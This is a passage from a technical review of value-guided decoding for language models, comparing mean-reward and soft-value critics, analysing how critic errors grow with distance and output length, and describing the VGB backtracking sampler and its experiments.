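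The critic's errors in this example average zero for every token, so it has no general bias towards rare tokens. The loss comes from steering too strongly, since steering with the same critic at η = 0.1 raises the mean Q by about 0.003. With an exact critic, no steering strength can turn a gain into a loss.

At high temperatures, the tilt is close to linear in the score, so at each prefix the reported gain is about Var(f)/η and the true gain is about Cov(f,Q)/η, with both taken under the base policy. If the errors are independent of Q and average zero, the true gain is about Var(Q)/η on average, the same as without errors, and the reported gain is larger by Var(e)/η. For tokens A, B and C, Var(Q) is 0.0006. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 add about 0.0014 to the variance of the scores, so the reported gain is about three times the true one. Gentle steering does harm on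 average only if the errors favour worse tokens strongly enough to outweigh the real differences in quality.

If no score is wrong by more than ε, steering can lose at most 2ε per token, because the mean errors under the two policies differ by at most 2ε at each prefix. Kakade and Langford quote the corresponding bound for discounted tasks and a policy that always takes the top-scoring action. The worst-case limit of 2ε per token is of little use for long outputs, where the losses can add up, and a developer seldom knows the largest error.

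Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how a policy comes to select overestimated actions in a simulated 15-by-15 grid. One corner gives a reward of 1. The squares along two walls give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so they are bad on average, but some look good by luck. The researchers collected 100 paths of 100 moves each, estimated the rewards from them and applied the tilting rule with a temperature of 0.1. In the run they illustrate, one round of improvement gave the best policy. Later rounds reused the same data, and the overestimated rewards spread to the values of other squares. A single round can still select overestimated actions, but its critic averages errors over the base policy's own behaviour, which the data cover best.

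Developers can also use the split to check the critic's total error. Steering already requires scores for the candidate tokens, so they can add up the reported gains along each guided output, average the totals and compare the result with the measured change in reward. If the reported gains average 0.20 and the reward rises by 0.05, errors account for the other 0.15. This check needs no extra completions from partial outputs, but it doesn't show where in the output the errors occur.

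### Improvement is not optimality

In Zhou and colleagues' left-or-right example, the exact critic scores the left turn higher, although after a right turn it would correctly identify the successful route.

The base policy takes each turn half the time, and the mean reward without steering is 0.075. The lemma shows how much each choice adds to that mean.

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going right | 0.378 | 0.007 |
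| Gain from the first choice | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Gain from the second choice | 0.358 | 0.006 |
| Mean reward after steering | 0.439 | 0.106 |

Both gains are positive at both temperatures, as the proof requires. Stronger steering quadruples the gain from the first choice, the only gain included in the first score. It also keeps the guided policy away from the one prefix where steering could produce a large gain. Zhou and colleagues prove that as η approaches zero, the policy always goes left and earns 0.1.

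They also derive the limiting KL divergence from the base policy, whose probabilities of going left and right are p_L and p_R. It is given as log(1/p_L) for steering with Q and log(1/p_R) for steering with soft values, which favour the right turn. They conclude that when p_L is much smaller than p_R, steering with Q ends up further from the base policy and earns less. But these divergences count only the first choice. After the right turn, the base policy takes the successful route with probability 0.05, so following that route adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the divergence for soft values. Steering with Q therefore has the larger divergence only if p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R. The conclusion about reward is unaffected.

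Frans and colleagues tested guidance on 17 simulated control tasks with a method that needs no explicit critic. Performance generally rose with guidance strength but sometimes declined beyond a certain point, which they suggest happened because the policy had moved too far from its data. That may be right, but the decline alone doesn't establish it, since stronger steering also lowers the mean reward in the left-or-right example, where the critic is perfect.

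Accuracy below the unsteered level is stronger evidence of errors in the critic, because steering with the base policy's exact Q can't cause it under the tilting rule. Zhou and colleagues found such a drop on GSM8K when they steered strongly with an estimate of that Q. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* calls methods that use base-model values suboptimal. As a criticism of the target, this means only that the methods fall short of the best policy, and they can still improve on the base policy.

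Repeating the process with a new exact critic each time does eventually lead to the best policy. In the left-or-right example, a second round at η = 0.1 is enough. The guided policy now earns almost 1 on the right, so its own Q favours going right, and the mean reward rises above 0.999. Barua and Khodadadian prove a general rate for policies that start by choosing every action with equal probability. With H steps, a reward of up to 1 at each step and |A| possible actions, the shortfall after T rounds is at most

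(ηH log|A| + H²)/T.

The total reward can't exceed H, so this bound is uninformative until the number of rounds exceeds the number of steps. Actual progress may be much faster, but the theory gives no reason to expect one round to come close to the optimum.

One round of steering can be enough with an exact critic but fail with one trained on rollouts. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two of the three actions lead left, one leads right, and the goal is at the right-hand end. The exact Q of a policy that acts at random is highest for moving right at every state, so always taking the top-scoring action leads straight to the goal. But with 50 states, the random policy needs about 10^15 moves on average to get there from the left-hand end. Any feasible number of rollouts from that end would almost certainly all fail, and a critic fitted to them would give every action the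 same score of zero.

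## When base-model rollouts give exactly the right value

Steering with the base policy's exact Q may take many rounds to approach the best policy, but steering with exact soft values reaches it in one round if "best" means the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence over complete outputs. For text, the soft value is an average over outputs that the base policy completes on its own, so a developer can remove the target error without generating any guided outputs.

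### Deriving the soft value

Treat a complete output y as a single choice with reward R(y). The designer wants the policy that maximises

E_π[R(y)] − η KL(π‖π0),

where both terms now cover whole outputs. The identity behind the tilting rule holds for any set of options, so it also works with complete outputs in place of tokens. The unique best policy is

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(R(y)/η) / E_π0[exp(R/η)].

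A language model writes one token at a time, so it needs next-token probabilities. To find them, add up π*(y) over every output that begins with prefix s and then token a. The total is proportional to the base policy's probability of writing s and then a, times the mean of exp(R/η) over its completions. Call that mean M(s,a), and let M(s) be the same mean over all completions of s. Dividing the total for s and a by the total for s alone gives

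π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) M(s,a) / M(s).

The soft value of a token is η log M(s,a), so this is the tilting rule with the soft value as the score.

Multiplying these probabilities along an output y confirms the result. For text, M(s,a) equals M of the prefix with a appended, so it appears in the numerator at one token and in the denominator at the next. These terms cancel, leaving π0(y) exp(R(y)/η) divided by M of the prompt, which is π*(y).

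Zhou and colleagues reach the same formula through a recursion that defines each prefix's value from the values of prefixes one token longer. When each token leads to only one possible next prefix, the recursion reduces to a single average, a result they credit to work going back to 2018. The critic can then learn from final rewards, without temporal-difference training. If the critic predicts the whole distribution of rewards, the developer can also change η without retraining.

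When the temperature η is large compared with the spread of rewards, the soft value exceeds the mean reward by about Var(R)/(2η), where the variance is over base-policy completions. As η falls towards zero, the soft value rises towards the highest reward any completion can receive. If all completions receive the same reward, the soft value equals the mean reward at every temperature.

One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments comes close to that last case. They trained small language models to find a path through a graph in which several equally long paths leave a central node. The models learned to pick the first step at random and follow that path to its end, so with d paths they reached the goal 1/d of the time. Steering with mean rewards worked about as well as steering with soft values, and both brought accuracy close to perfect. After the first step, the unsteered model's success is almost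 certain or almost impossible, so the two targets differ little.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that steering by mean reward is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time. They describe this objective as more restrictive than the one over complete outputs. Their experiments nevertheless compare methods by the trade-off between reward and KL divergence over complete outputs, and they note that this favours competing methods trained for that trade-off.

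### The price of the right turn

In the left-or-right example, the soft value of the right turn is η log(0.05 exp(1/η) + 0.95). The left turn has a soft value of 0.1 at every temperature η.

| η | Soft value of the right turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 |

The figure of 0.70 is the reward minus a KL penalty. After a right turn at η = 0.1, the best policy takes the successful route more than 99.9% of the time, while the base policy takes it only 5% of the time. This difference adds 2.99 to the KL divergence. At 0.1 per unit, the penalty is 0.30, which leaves 0.70 of a reward close to 1.

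The preference switches near η = 0.73. Above that temperature, the left turn has the higher soft value, because the penalty for departing so far from the base policy outweighs the extra reward. The mean-reward score is higher for the left turn at every temperature.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

When an output can only succeed or fail, the soft value depends on one number. Let p(s,a) be the base policy's probability of success after token a. Successful completions contribute exp(1/η) to the mean and failures contribute 1, so

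M(s,a) = 1 + p(s,a) (exp(1/η) − 1).

Taking η log M(s,a) therefore converts an ordinary critic's prediction into the soft value.

At η = 0.1, exp(1/η) is about 22,000. Unless success is extremely rare, the 1 hardly matters and the weight is proportional to p(s,a). As η approaches zero, the rule becomes

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) p(s,a) / p(s).

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the base policy's next token was a, given that its output went on to succeed. When these token probabilities are multiplied along an output, the intermediate success probabilities cancel, just as M did. A correct output y therefore has probability π0(y)/p, where p is the base policy's success rate on the prompt, and an incorrect output has probability zero. This means that weighting tokens by exact success probabilities samples from the base policy conditioned on success, with correct outputs keeping their relative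 frequencies. The KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/p).

A developer who can check finished outputs can get the same distribution without a critic by sampling from the base policy until an output succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an exact critic can reduce the work by a factor that grows exponentially with output length. For example, if only one sequence of 40 coin-toss tokens is correct, repeated sampling needs about a trillion attempts on average. With an exact critic, the first attempt succeeds because the critic raises the correct token's probability from 1/2 to 1 at each step.

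Mean-reward steering uses the same success probabilities but weights each token by exp(p/η). The table shows how strongly each rule favours the better of two tokens at η = 0.1, before multiplying by the base probabilities.

| Success rates of the two tokens | Soft-value steering | Mean-reward steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 9.6 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 2.0 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

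When one token succeeds twice as often as another, soft-value steering prefers it by 2 to 1. If steering continues, the success rate exceeds 99.9% after either token, so the choice barely affects the reward, but it does change how far the policy has to move. Raising a 20% chance of success to near certainty takes a KL divergence of 1.61, while starting from 40% takes 0.92. The difference is log 2, which produces the factor of 2.

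If the base policy writes everything after this token, the stronger preference is better. Suppose the base policy chooses the two tokens equally often and so succeeds 30% of the time. Soft-value weighting of this one choice raises the success rate to 33.3%, and mean-reward weighting raises it to 37.6%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gain from weighting a single choice by success probability. The gain, as a fraction of the original success rate, equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of Q to its mean. Here that is (0.1/0.3)², or one ninth, which matches the rise from 30% to 33.3%.

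Roughly speaking, soft values separate tokens more sharply than mean rewards when success rates are below the temperature η, and less sharply when they are above it. The soft-value preference for one token over another can never exceed the ratio of their success probabilities, so for rates of 0.2 and 0.4 it stays below 2 to 1 however small η becomes. For the same rates, the mean-reward preference grows without limit as η falls, and is nearly 500 million to 1 at η = 0.01.

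### Comparing the two targets in practice

Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯, their soft-value method, with Controlled Decoding, Mudgal and colleagues' mean-reward method. They steered two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with critics built on a 1-billion-parameter model. They tested both methods on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

| Test set and base model | Base accuracy | Controlled Decoding: accuracy | KL | Q♯: accuracy | KL |
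|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 6.39 | 78.4% | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 7.43 | 85.1% | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 15.27 | 27.1% | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 26.8 | 46.7% | 8.69 |

Q♯ was more accurate in all four comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The MATH test used 500 problems with one output each, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The difference in KL divergence from the base model is much clearer, since Controlled Decoding's was two to three times as large.

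Both accuracy and KL divergence depend on how strongly each method steers, so testing each method at only one setting gives a weak comparison. Zhou and colleagues also varied η on held-out GSM8K problems. Q♯ was more accurate at a given KL divergence. As η fell, the KL divergence of Controlled Decoding rose sharply while that of Q♯ stayed more stable, as the ceiling on soft-value preferences predicts.

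Even so, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the target. Q♯ trains its critic as a classifier and adds a second round of training data that begins with guided text, while Controlled Decoding uses squared error and a fixed dataset. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the loss separately by training one-round versions of Q♯ with each loss. On held-out problems, squared error lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 81.4% on GSM8K with Llama 3, and from 67.4% to 65.4% on MATH with Llama 3.1. Those drops are larger than Q♯'s leads over Controlled Decoding on the corresponding test sets, so the target may have contributed nothing to the difference in accuracy. The target more plausibly affected KL divergence, because the formulas give a reason to expect that effect.

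For 0/1 rewards, a developer could easily run a cleaner test by training one critic to predict success, then steering once with its predictions and once with the soft values computed from them. Both runs would use the same data, loss and network.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied only the target, though in fine-tuning. The method estimates a value for each prompt from base-model outputs, then trains the model's weights using the difference between each reward and that value. Setting the temperature in the estimate to infinity gives the mean reward. Lowering it towards 1/8 steadily improved the training reward and the accuracy on MATH problems. This supports the soft target only indirectly, because the method uses one value per prompt and doesn't score individual tokens.

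The Q♯ results also suggest that critic error matters more than any remaining target error. With exact soft values at η = 0.1, steering would succeed on more than 99% of attempts at any problem that the base model solves at least 1% of the time. On GSM8K, the most common answer among eight unsteered Llama 3 outputs was correct for 85.8% of problems, so the base model has a reasonable chance on at least about that many. Yet steering reached only 78.4% accuracy. The KL divergence of 2.65 is also higher than exact steering would usually need, since it is enough to make success certain on a problem that the base model solves just 7% of the time.

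### When success is rare

Rare successes make the average in the formula hard to estimate. At η = 0.1, one completion with a reward of 1 adds as much to M as 22,000 completions with a reward of 0.

Suppose a developer samples eight base-policy completions after the right turn in the left-or-right example, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding. With probability 0.66, all eight fail and the estimated soft value is 0. If exactly one succeeds, the estimate is 0.79. The true value is 0.70, but the estimates average 0.27 because taking the logarithm of a noisy mean biases the result downwards.

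Brantley and colleagues prove that their method works if the base model's success rate on every prompt is above a fixed minimum. They illustrate this with a rate of 5%, at which 50 samples contain a correct answer more than 90% of the time. In practice they used eight samples per prompt, and accuracy levelled off at about that number. They also estimated values at a temperature of 0.5 but trained the policy at 0.001. This makes the estimates smoother, but the quantity they estimate no longer matches the policy's objective.

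A trained critic also needs some successes to learn from. For 0/1 rewards, Zhou and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on 1/p, where p is the base policy's success rate, and does not grow exponentially with 1/η. Very strong steering therefore needn't require vastly more data, provided the base policy succeeds often enough. Zhou and colleagues discarded training problems whose 16 sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. That rule would remove a problem with a 5% success rate 44% of the time, because all 16 samples would be wrong.

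Soft-value steering also needs more precise value estimates when success is rare. If the critic predicts 0.002 for a token whose true success rate is 0.001, soft-value steering at η = 0.1 nearly doubles the token's weight, while mean-reward steering raises it by 1%. Estimating a success rate of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 independent rollouts. When success is common, mean-reward steering is more sensitive to error. Predicting 0.42 instead of 0.40 raises the weight by 22% under mean-reward steering and by 5% under soft-value steering.

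### When luck affects the reward

The derivation assumes that the policy makes every random choice between the prompt and the reward, which isn't true when a model talks to a user or calls a tool. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool-using model as a policy that alternates with an environment. The model writes some reasoning and code, the environment returns an observation, and both become part of the next state. The paper's KL penalty applies only to what the model writes.

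An interpreter that always returns the same result for the same program causes no difficulty. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes such deterministic environments from those that add their own randomness, which it represents as a separate source of noise. Drawing that noise in advance would make the environment formally deterministic, but the policy still couldn't see or choose the noise.

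Consider a choice between a sure payment of 0.5 and a lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The ticket's mean reward is 0.1, but at η = 0.1 the rollout formula gives it a score of 0.1 log(0.1 exp(10) + 0.9), or 0.77, which is higher than the sure payment's 0.5. If the base policy chooses each option half the time, its mean reward is 0.30. Steering with the formula makes the policy choose the ticket 94% of the time and lowers the mean to 0.13. The right score for the ticket is 0.1, and steering with that score raises the mean to 0.49.

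In the left-or-right example, the right turn also occasionally gives a reward of 1 and otherwise 0, but its high score was correct. The base policy chose the route after the turn, so a guided policy could choose a better one, whereas no policy can choose the winning ticket. A critic trained only on final rewards can't distinguish outcomes that depend on the policy's choices from those that depend on luck.

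Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking, because one very good outcome can dominate the score even when bad outcomes are likely. He attributes the error to assuming that the agent can influence the environment's random events, with a penalty for moving them away from their true probabilities. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) makes that assumption adjustable, with separate weights for changes to the policy and the environment. A positive weight on the environment gives risk-seeking behaviour, and a negative weight gives risk-averse behaviour.

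Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed. The value before the policy acts is still η times the logarithm of the mean of exp(value/η), but the value before the environment responds is the ordinary mean over its possible responses.

With 0/1 rewards, the uncorrected formula does less damage. It always increases with the base policy's success probability, so by the earlier proof an exact version can't lower the success rate. Russo proves the same for conditioning on success. However, the formula can still favour the worse option. Suppose a coding agent can either write a function itself, which the base policy gets right 30% of the time, or call a server that responds 40% of the time. At η = 0.1, the uncorrected formula favours the server by 4 to 3. Yet continued steering could make the agent's own function correct almost every time, while it can't make the server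 more reliable. The corrected scores are 0.88 for writing the function and 0.40 for calling the server, which favours the function by about 121 to 1. If the base policy tries each option equally often, success rises from 35% to about 66% with the uncorrected formula and to more than 99% with the corrected one.

Russo similarly distinguishes good actions from "lucky draws", which a policy can't repeat by imitating the actions that preceded them. In one of his examples, two slot-machine arms pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and conditioning on success raises the success rate only from 0.5 to 0.50005. For text with a reliable checker, conditioning on success would make every output succeed, because the policy also generates everything after its first choice.

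A noisy reward causes the same problem even when all the text comes from the model itself. If a judge's scores for the same output vary between occasions, the exponential average favours outputs with erratic scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that this average of an uncertain reward is at least as high as the reward's mean. To avoid this, the developer can average the judge's scores for each output before taking the exponential.

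Correcting for a random environment takes more computation. It still doesn't require guided rollouts, since both kinds of average use only the base policy and the environment. But a separate logarithm applies after each response, so one completion per response is not enough. Scoring one tool call with eight possible responses and eight completions after each takes 64 rollouts, and every further call in the same output adds another layer of averaging.

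## How distance and output length magnify critic errors

Soft values remove the target error, but a learned critic still has fitting error, which can be much larger on the guided policy's outputs than on the base policy's. The increase depends on how far the guided policy has moved from the base policy and, for many critics, on output length.

### Density ratios and coverage

Let e be the critic's fitting error and w the density ratio, as before. Averaging under the guided policy is the same as averaging under the base policy with weights w, so

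E_d1[e²] = E_d0[w e²] ≤ C E_d0[e²],

where C is the largest value of w. This C is a measure of coverage. When it is small, everything the guided policy produces also turns up reasonably often in the base policy's data.

Suppose a critic has a mean squared error of 0.001 on base-policy outputs. If a developer keeps the best of 16 complete outputs, no output becomes more than 16 times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the chosen outputs is at most 0.016. If steering instead makes each token in some 500-token output 1.05 times as likely, for example by raising its probability from 0.60 to 0.63, the whole output becomes 1.05^500, or about 4 × 10^10, times as likely. The bound on the mean squared error is then about 40 million, which guarantees nothing because the squared error of a predicted success probability can't exceed 1.

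That is a worst case, in which the critic's errors occur exactly where the ratio is highest. The KL divergence gives a more typical figure, because it is the average logarithm of the ratio. Zhou and colleagues measured divergences of 8.69 and 26.8 on MATH with Llama 3.1, which correspond to geometric mean ratios of about 6,000 and 4 × 10^11, so ratios this large occur in practice.

Rohatgi and colleagues distinguish coverage of whole outputs from coverage of single tokens. Output coverage is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the ideal policy and the base policy give a complete output, and token coverage is the largest such ratio for a next token. If the token ratio never exceeds 2, the output ratio can still reach 2^H for outputs of H tokens. Sampling complete outputs and checking them takes a number of attempts proportional to the output ratio, and they prove that no method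 restricted to final rewards can do much better in general. Steering with an exact critic takes time proportional to H times the token ratio. This gap is the main theoretical reason for using a critic on partial outputs.

### Why exact success probabilities limit the ratio

A ratio of 1.05 per token can't continue for 500 tokens if the scores are exact success probabilities. Let p(s) be the base policy's chance of success from prefix s. Weighting tokens by success probability multiplies the probability of each token by p(s_(t+1))/p(s_t), as the previous section showed. Over the first t tokens the product is

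[p(s_1)/p(s_0)] × [p(s_2)/p(s_1)] × … × [p(s_t)/p(s_(t−1))] = p(s_t)/p(s_0) ≤ 1/p(s_0).

The product telescopes, as it did for complete outputs. If the base policy solves a problem 5% of the time, no prefix or output becomes more than 20 times as likely, whether the output has 500 tokens or 50,000. A factor of 1.05 per token would raise the success probability from 5% to 98% after 61 tokens, leaving almost no room for further increases.

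Exact mean-reward steering also limits how much a sequence's probability can grow, but less tightly. By Jensen's inequality, the normaliser Z(s) is at least exp(V(s)/η), so steering multiplies each token's probability by at most exp(A(s,a)/η). Over a sequence, the advantages add up to the change in value, which is at most 1 − p(s_0) for 0/1 rewards. With p(s_0) = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the sequence's probability can grow by a factor of at most exp(9.5), or about 13,000.

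A learned critic may have no useful limit. Let W(s) be its estimate of the success probability from s, and let W̄(s) be the average of its estimates one token later, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. Steering divides by W̄(s), because the new probabilities must sum to one. The ratio after t tokens is therefore

[W(s_t)/W̄(s_0)] × [W(s_1)/W̄(s_1)] × … × [W(s_(t−1))/W̄(s_(t−1))].

A critic is consistent if, at every prefix, its score W(s) equals W̄(s), the average score of the prefix's continuations. True success probabilities have this property, since the chance of success now is the average of the chances after the next token. For a consistent critic, all the factors after the first equal 1, so the earlier limit applies again. If every prefix along some path scores 5% above the average of its continuations, each token multiplies the product by another 1.05.

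Ordinary regression fits a score to each prefix without making the scores consistent with one another, so errors that look harmless at any single prefix can multiply.

### A small bias repeated at every token

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a three-letter alphabet. The base policy picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each of H positions, and an output succeeds if it contains no *c*. From a prefix of length h without a *c*, the true success probability is (2/3)^(H−h). The critic is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε.

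A prefix's score is too high by a factor of at most 1 + ε, whether the prefix contains one a or 300. But steering applies the error again at each position, so the guided policy writes an a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. At ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.524, and an output of 400 letters contains about 210 a's on average instead of 200.

The total variation distance from the ideal distribution grows roughly as ε√H until it nears its maximum of 1, because the expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to H while the natural spread in their number grows only as √H. For ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.37 at 400 and 0.66 at 1,600. The error for some outputs is much larger than this average suggests. At 10,000 letters, the half of the ideal outputs with the fewest a's are each at least 85,000 times less likely than they should be.

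No reward is lost, because the guided policy never writes c and so every output succeeds. At 400 letters, the base policy would succeed less than once in 10^70 attempts. A developer who wants only a correct answer loses nothing, but someone who needs the base policy's variety, such as a user generating test cases or several different drafts, is worse off.

A steering rule that ignores small differences in score would avoid the drift here. Einbinder and colleagues point out that their cut-off rule gives exactly the intended probabilities unless an error moves a token's score across the cut-off. In the three-letter task, a suitable cut-off rejects c and leaves a and b equally likely.

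For critics in general, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor κ of the truth, the distance from the ideal distribution is at most H√(2 log κ). The dependence on H is loose. Each token's log probability ratio is at most 2 log κ in absolute value, which limits the KL divergence per token to 2(log κ)². Summing over H tokens and applying Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, gives a bound of √H log κ, which matches the growth in the example.

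For a consistent critic, the paper proves a bound of √(2 log κ), which does not depend on length. One such critic comes from training a second policy and defining the scores through its probabilities, so that the score rises by the ratio of the second policy's token probability to the base policy's. Steering with these scores is equivalent to sampling from the second policy. The paper offers the bound as an explanation for earlier evidence that critics defined this way guide token choices better than directly fitted ones.

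The bound helps only if κ stays small. If a second policy's token probabilities are all 5% too high along a 500-token output, the score it implies at the end is wrong by a factor of 4 × 10^10. The second policy's own errors can multiply in this way even though consistency stops disagreements between neighbouring scores from doing so.

### A critic that is one token late

In another of the paper's examples, steering fails to improve the reward. The base policy writes H random bits, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and the temperature η is 1/H. Ideal steering would write 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The critic gives each prefix the correct score for the prefix one bit shorter.

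The critic gives both candidates for the next bit the same score because they share the same prefix, so steering does nothing and the mean reward stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.73. Yet before taking the logarithm, each score is within a factor of 1.86 of the true value. In units of reward, each error is at most 0.62/H, where H is the output length in bits, or 0.0012 for 500 bits. Over 500 bits, errors of this size together reduce the mean reward by 0.23.

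Coverage does not reveal this failure. The guided policy is identical to the base policy, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and there is no shift error. Steering fails because the fitting error falls on exactly the differences it needs and removes them.

The late score is still useful. It can't help choose the next bit, but one step later it shows whether the last choice was good, so a sampler that can delete tokens can use it.

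### Sampling with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues built such a sampler, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). It treats all possible prefixes as a tree with the prompt at the root, one branch for each next token, and finished outputs at the tips. Ordinary steering only moves outwards. VGB moves as follows:

1. Start at the prompt with no tokens written.
2. At prefix s, give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the critic's score for the extended prefix.
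3. Give deletion of the last token a weight equal to the critic's score for s. Deletion is impossible at the prompt, and it is the only possible move from a finished output.
4. With probability 1/2 stay put. Otherwise choose a move in proportion to the weights.
5. After a set number of steps, return the current text if it is finished, and start again if it is not.

Where the true reward is available, it replaces the critic's score for finished outputs. (The scores here are on the scale of success probabilities. For general rewards they estimate the mean of exp(reward/η), as in the soft value.)

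With an exact critic, the weights of the possible next tokens add up to the score of the current prefix, so the sampler is as likely to delete as to write. Critic errors make it more likely to delete overrated tokens. In the three-letter task with ε = 0.1, a move from a prefix ending in the overrated letter a deletes that letter with probability 0.51, compared with 0.49 for b. With the late critic, at positions away from the two ends of the output, a move deletes a final 0 with probability 0.65 and a final 1 with probability 0.41.

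Among finished outputs, the sampler's long-run frequencies are exactly the ideal ones, however wrong the critic is about partial outputs. Each link in the tree has a weight equal to the base probability of the longer prefix times that prefix's score. At each position, the sampler chooses among the adjoining links in proportion to their weights, so the long-run share of time it spends at a position is proportional to the total weight of the links there. A finished output has only one link, whose weight is its base probability times its true reward weight, and this product gives the ideal relative frequencies. The critic's errors affect how long the sampler takes to reach those frequencies.

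The paper proves an upper limit on that time when every partial score is within a factor 1 + ε of the truth and the true final reward is available. Apart from logarithmic factors, this limit on the number of steps grows as H²(1 + ε)^4. The sampler can't get trapped in any branch for long, because the link out of the branch has a weight comparable to the total weight of the links at each depth inside it, and there are at most H depths.

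The factor of H² arises because a walk that moves forwards and backwards with equal probability takes about H² moves to cover a distance of H, or 250,000 moves for 500 tokens. The sampler is at a finished output only about 1/(2H) of the time, so it may need many restarts, which raises the total to about H³. Making it stay longer at finished outputs brings the total back to H². This is far fewer steps than the exponential number unguided sampling needs in the three-letter task, but many more than the H steps of ordinary steering.

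Without the true final reward, the critic's errors on finished outputs remain, but their effect does not grow with length. If the critic's scores for finished outputs are within a factor κ of their true values, the limiting probability of each finished output is within a factor κ² of its ideal value.

A second theorem drops the requirement that every score be accurate. The ratio of the critic's score to the true score, and the inverse of that ratio, need only average at most 1 + ε over prefixes of ideal outputs. The guarantee is weaker because the sampler may get stuck in branches where the critic is badly wrong. For all but a share δ of ideal outputs, VGB generates each output with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its ideal probability. A developer can then draw many outputs and keep one with a high reward.

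For 500 tokens and ε = δ = 0.1, this fraction is about 1/290,000. The number of steps grows as H^5(1 + ε)^6/δ^4, which exceeds 10^17 even before constants and logarithmic factors. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise these powers. The theorem shows that the number of steps need not grow exponentially with length, but its bound is too large to use as a practical step count.

### Tests of backtracking

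The experiments used a faster version of VGB that stops at the first finished output, and the guarantees don't cover this version. In the three-letter task, with trained critics and outputs of 5 to 10 letters, VGB came closer to the ideal distribution than ordinary steering did, and its advantage grew with length. The number of steps rose roughly as H² when the critic had plenty of training data, but sometimes much faster when it had little.

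Late feedback arose naturally in a parity task. The base policy writes groups of four or five bits, and the last bit of each group shows whether the sum of the others is odd or even. An output succeeds if all these last bits are 0. The second-to-last bit in each group determines the outcome, but to judge it the critic must compute a parity, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Reading the last bit once it has appeared is easy. If the critic has learned only to read that bit, ordinary steering has a 50% chance of getting each group right, so with ten groups an attempt succeeds about once in 1,024. After the earliest stages of critic training, VGB found successful outputs in less time than ordinary steering, and its advantage grew with length. The benefit was greatest while the critic could read the last bits but had not yet learned to compute the parities.

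The bracket-matching task used a small language model trained on balanced strings of round and square brackets. Square brackets made up 80% of the training data, so the model did badly on an opening that contained only round ones. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a critic on 10,000 completions of one such opening and drew 3,000 completions with each method, without using the true reward. In the table, momentum makes the sampler less likely to reverse direction, and blockwise best-of-8 draws eight candidates for each token and keeps the one with the highest score.

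| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Ordinary steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Blockwise best-of-8 | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |

Backtracking turned a mediocre result into a good one without the loss of variety caused by always keeping the top-scoring token. The 393 steps are close to the theoretical average of 17², or 289, for an exact critic. But VGB used 23 times as many steps as ordinary steering. With a reliable checker, a developer could use the same number of steps to make 23 steered attempts and almost certainly get a correct output. Without a checker, the critic could rerank those 23 attempts, but the experiment did not compare VGB with this method.

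The critic's scores also support the late-feedback explanation. Ordinary steering most often made its first mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of the 17 positions, and the average score fell quickly afterwards. The score often fell too late to prevent the mistake but early enough for the sampler to delete it.

Another test compared where opening brackets appeared in successful outputs, using 12 difficult openings and the true reward at the last position. VGB was closer than ordinary steering to the ideal distribution on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. It took about 416 steps per output. Sampling from the base model until an output succeeded gives the ideal distribution exactly and took about 604 steps, only 45% more. Momentum, which had sharply reduced the number of steps, lost most of VGB's improvement in distribution.

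In the code task, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a short Python function. VGB matched the ideal distribution of list lengths more closely than ordinary steering did, with an error of 70 compared with 92, a difference of about two standard errors. The mix of data types and the share of distinct test cases were about the same for both methods. VGB was also more accurate when the critic's input was the average of the model's internal representations over all the tokens so far, but not when it was the representation of the last token alone. Whether backtracking helps therefore depends partly on what the critic can detect after a mistake.

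These tests use small models and outputs of at most 50 tokens. They show that backtracking can correct the kind of errors the theory describes, but they don't establish that it is worth the extra computation for reasoning that is thousands of tokens long.

### Why accuracy on base-policy outputs is not enough

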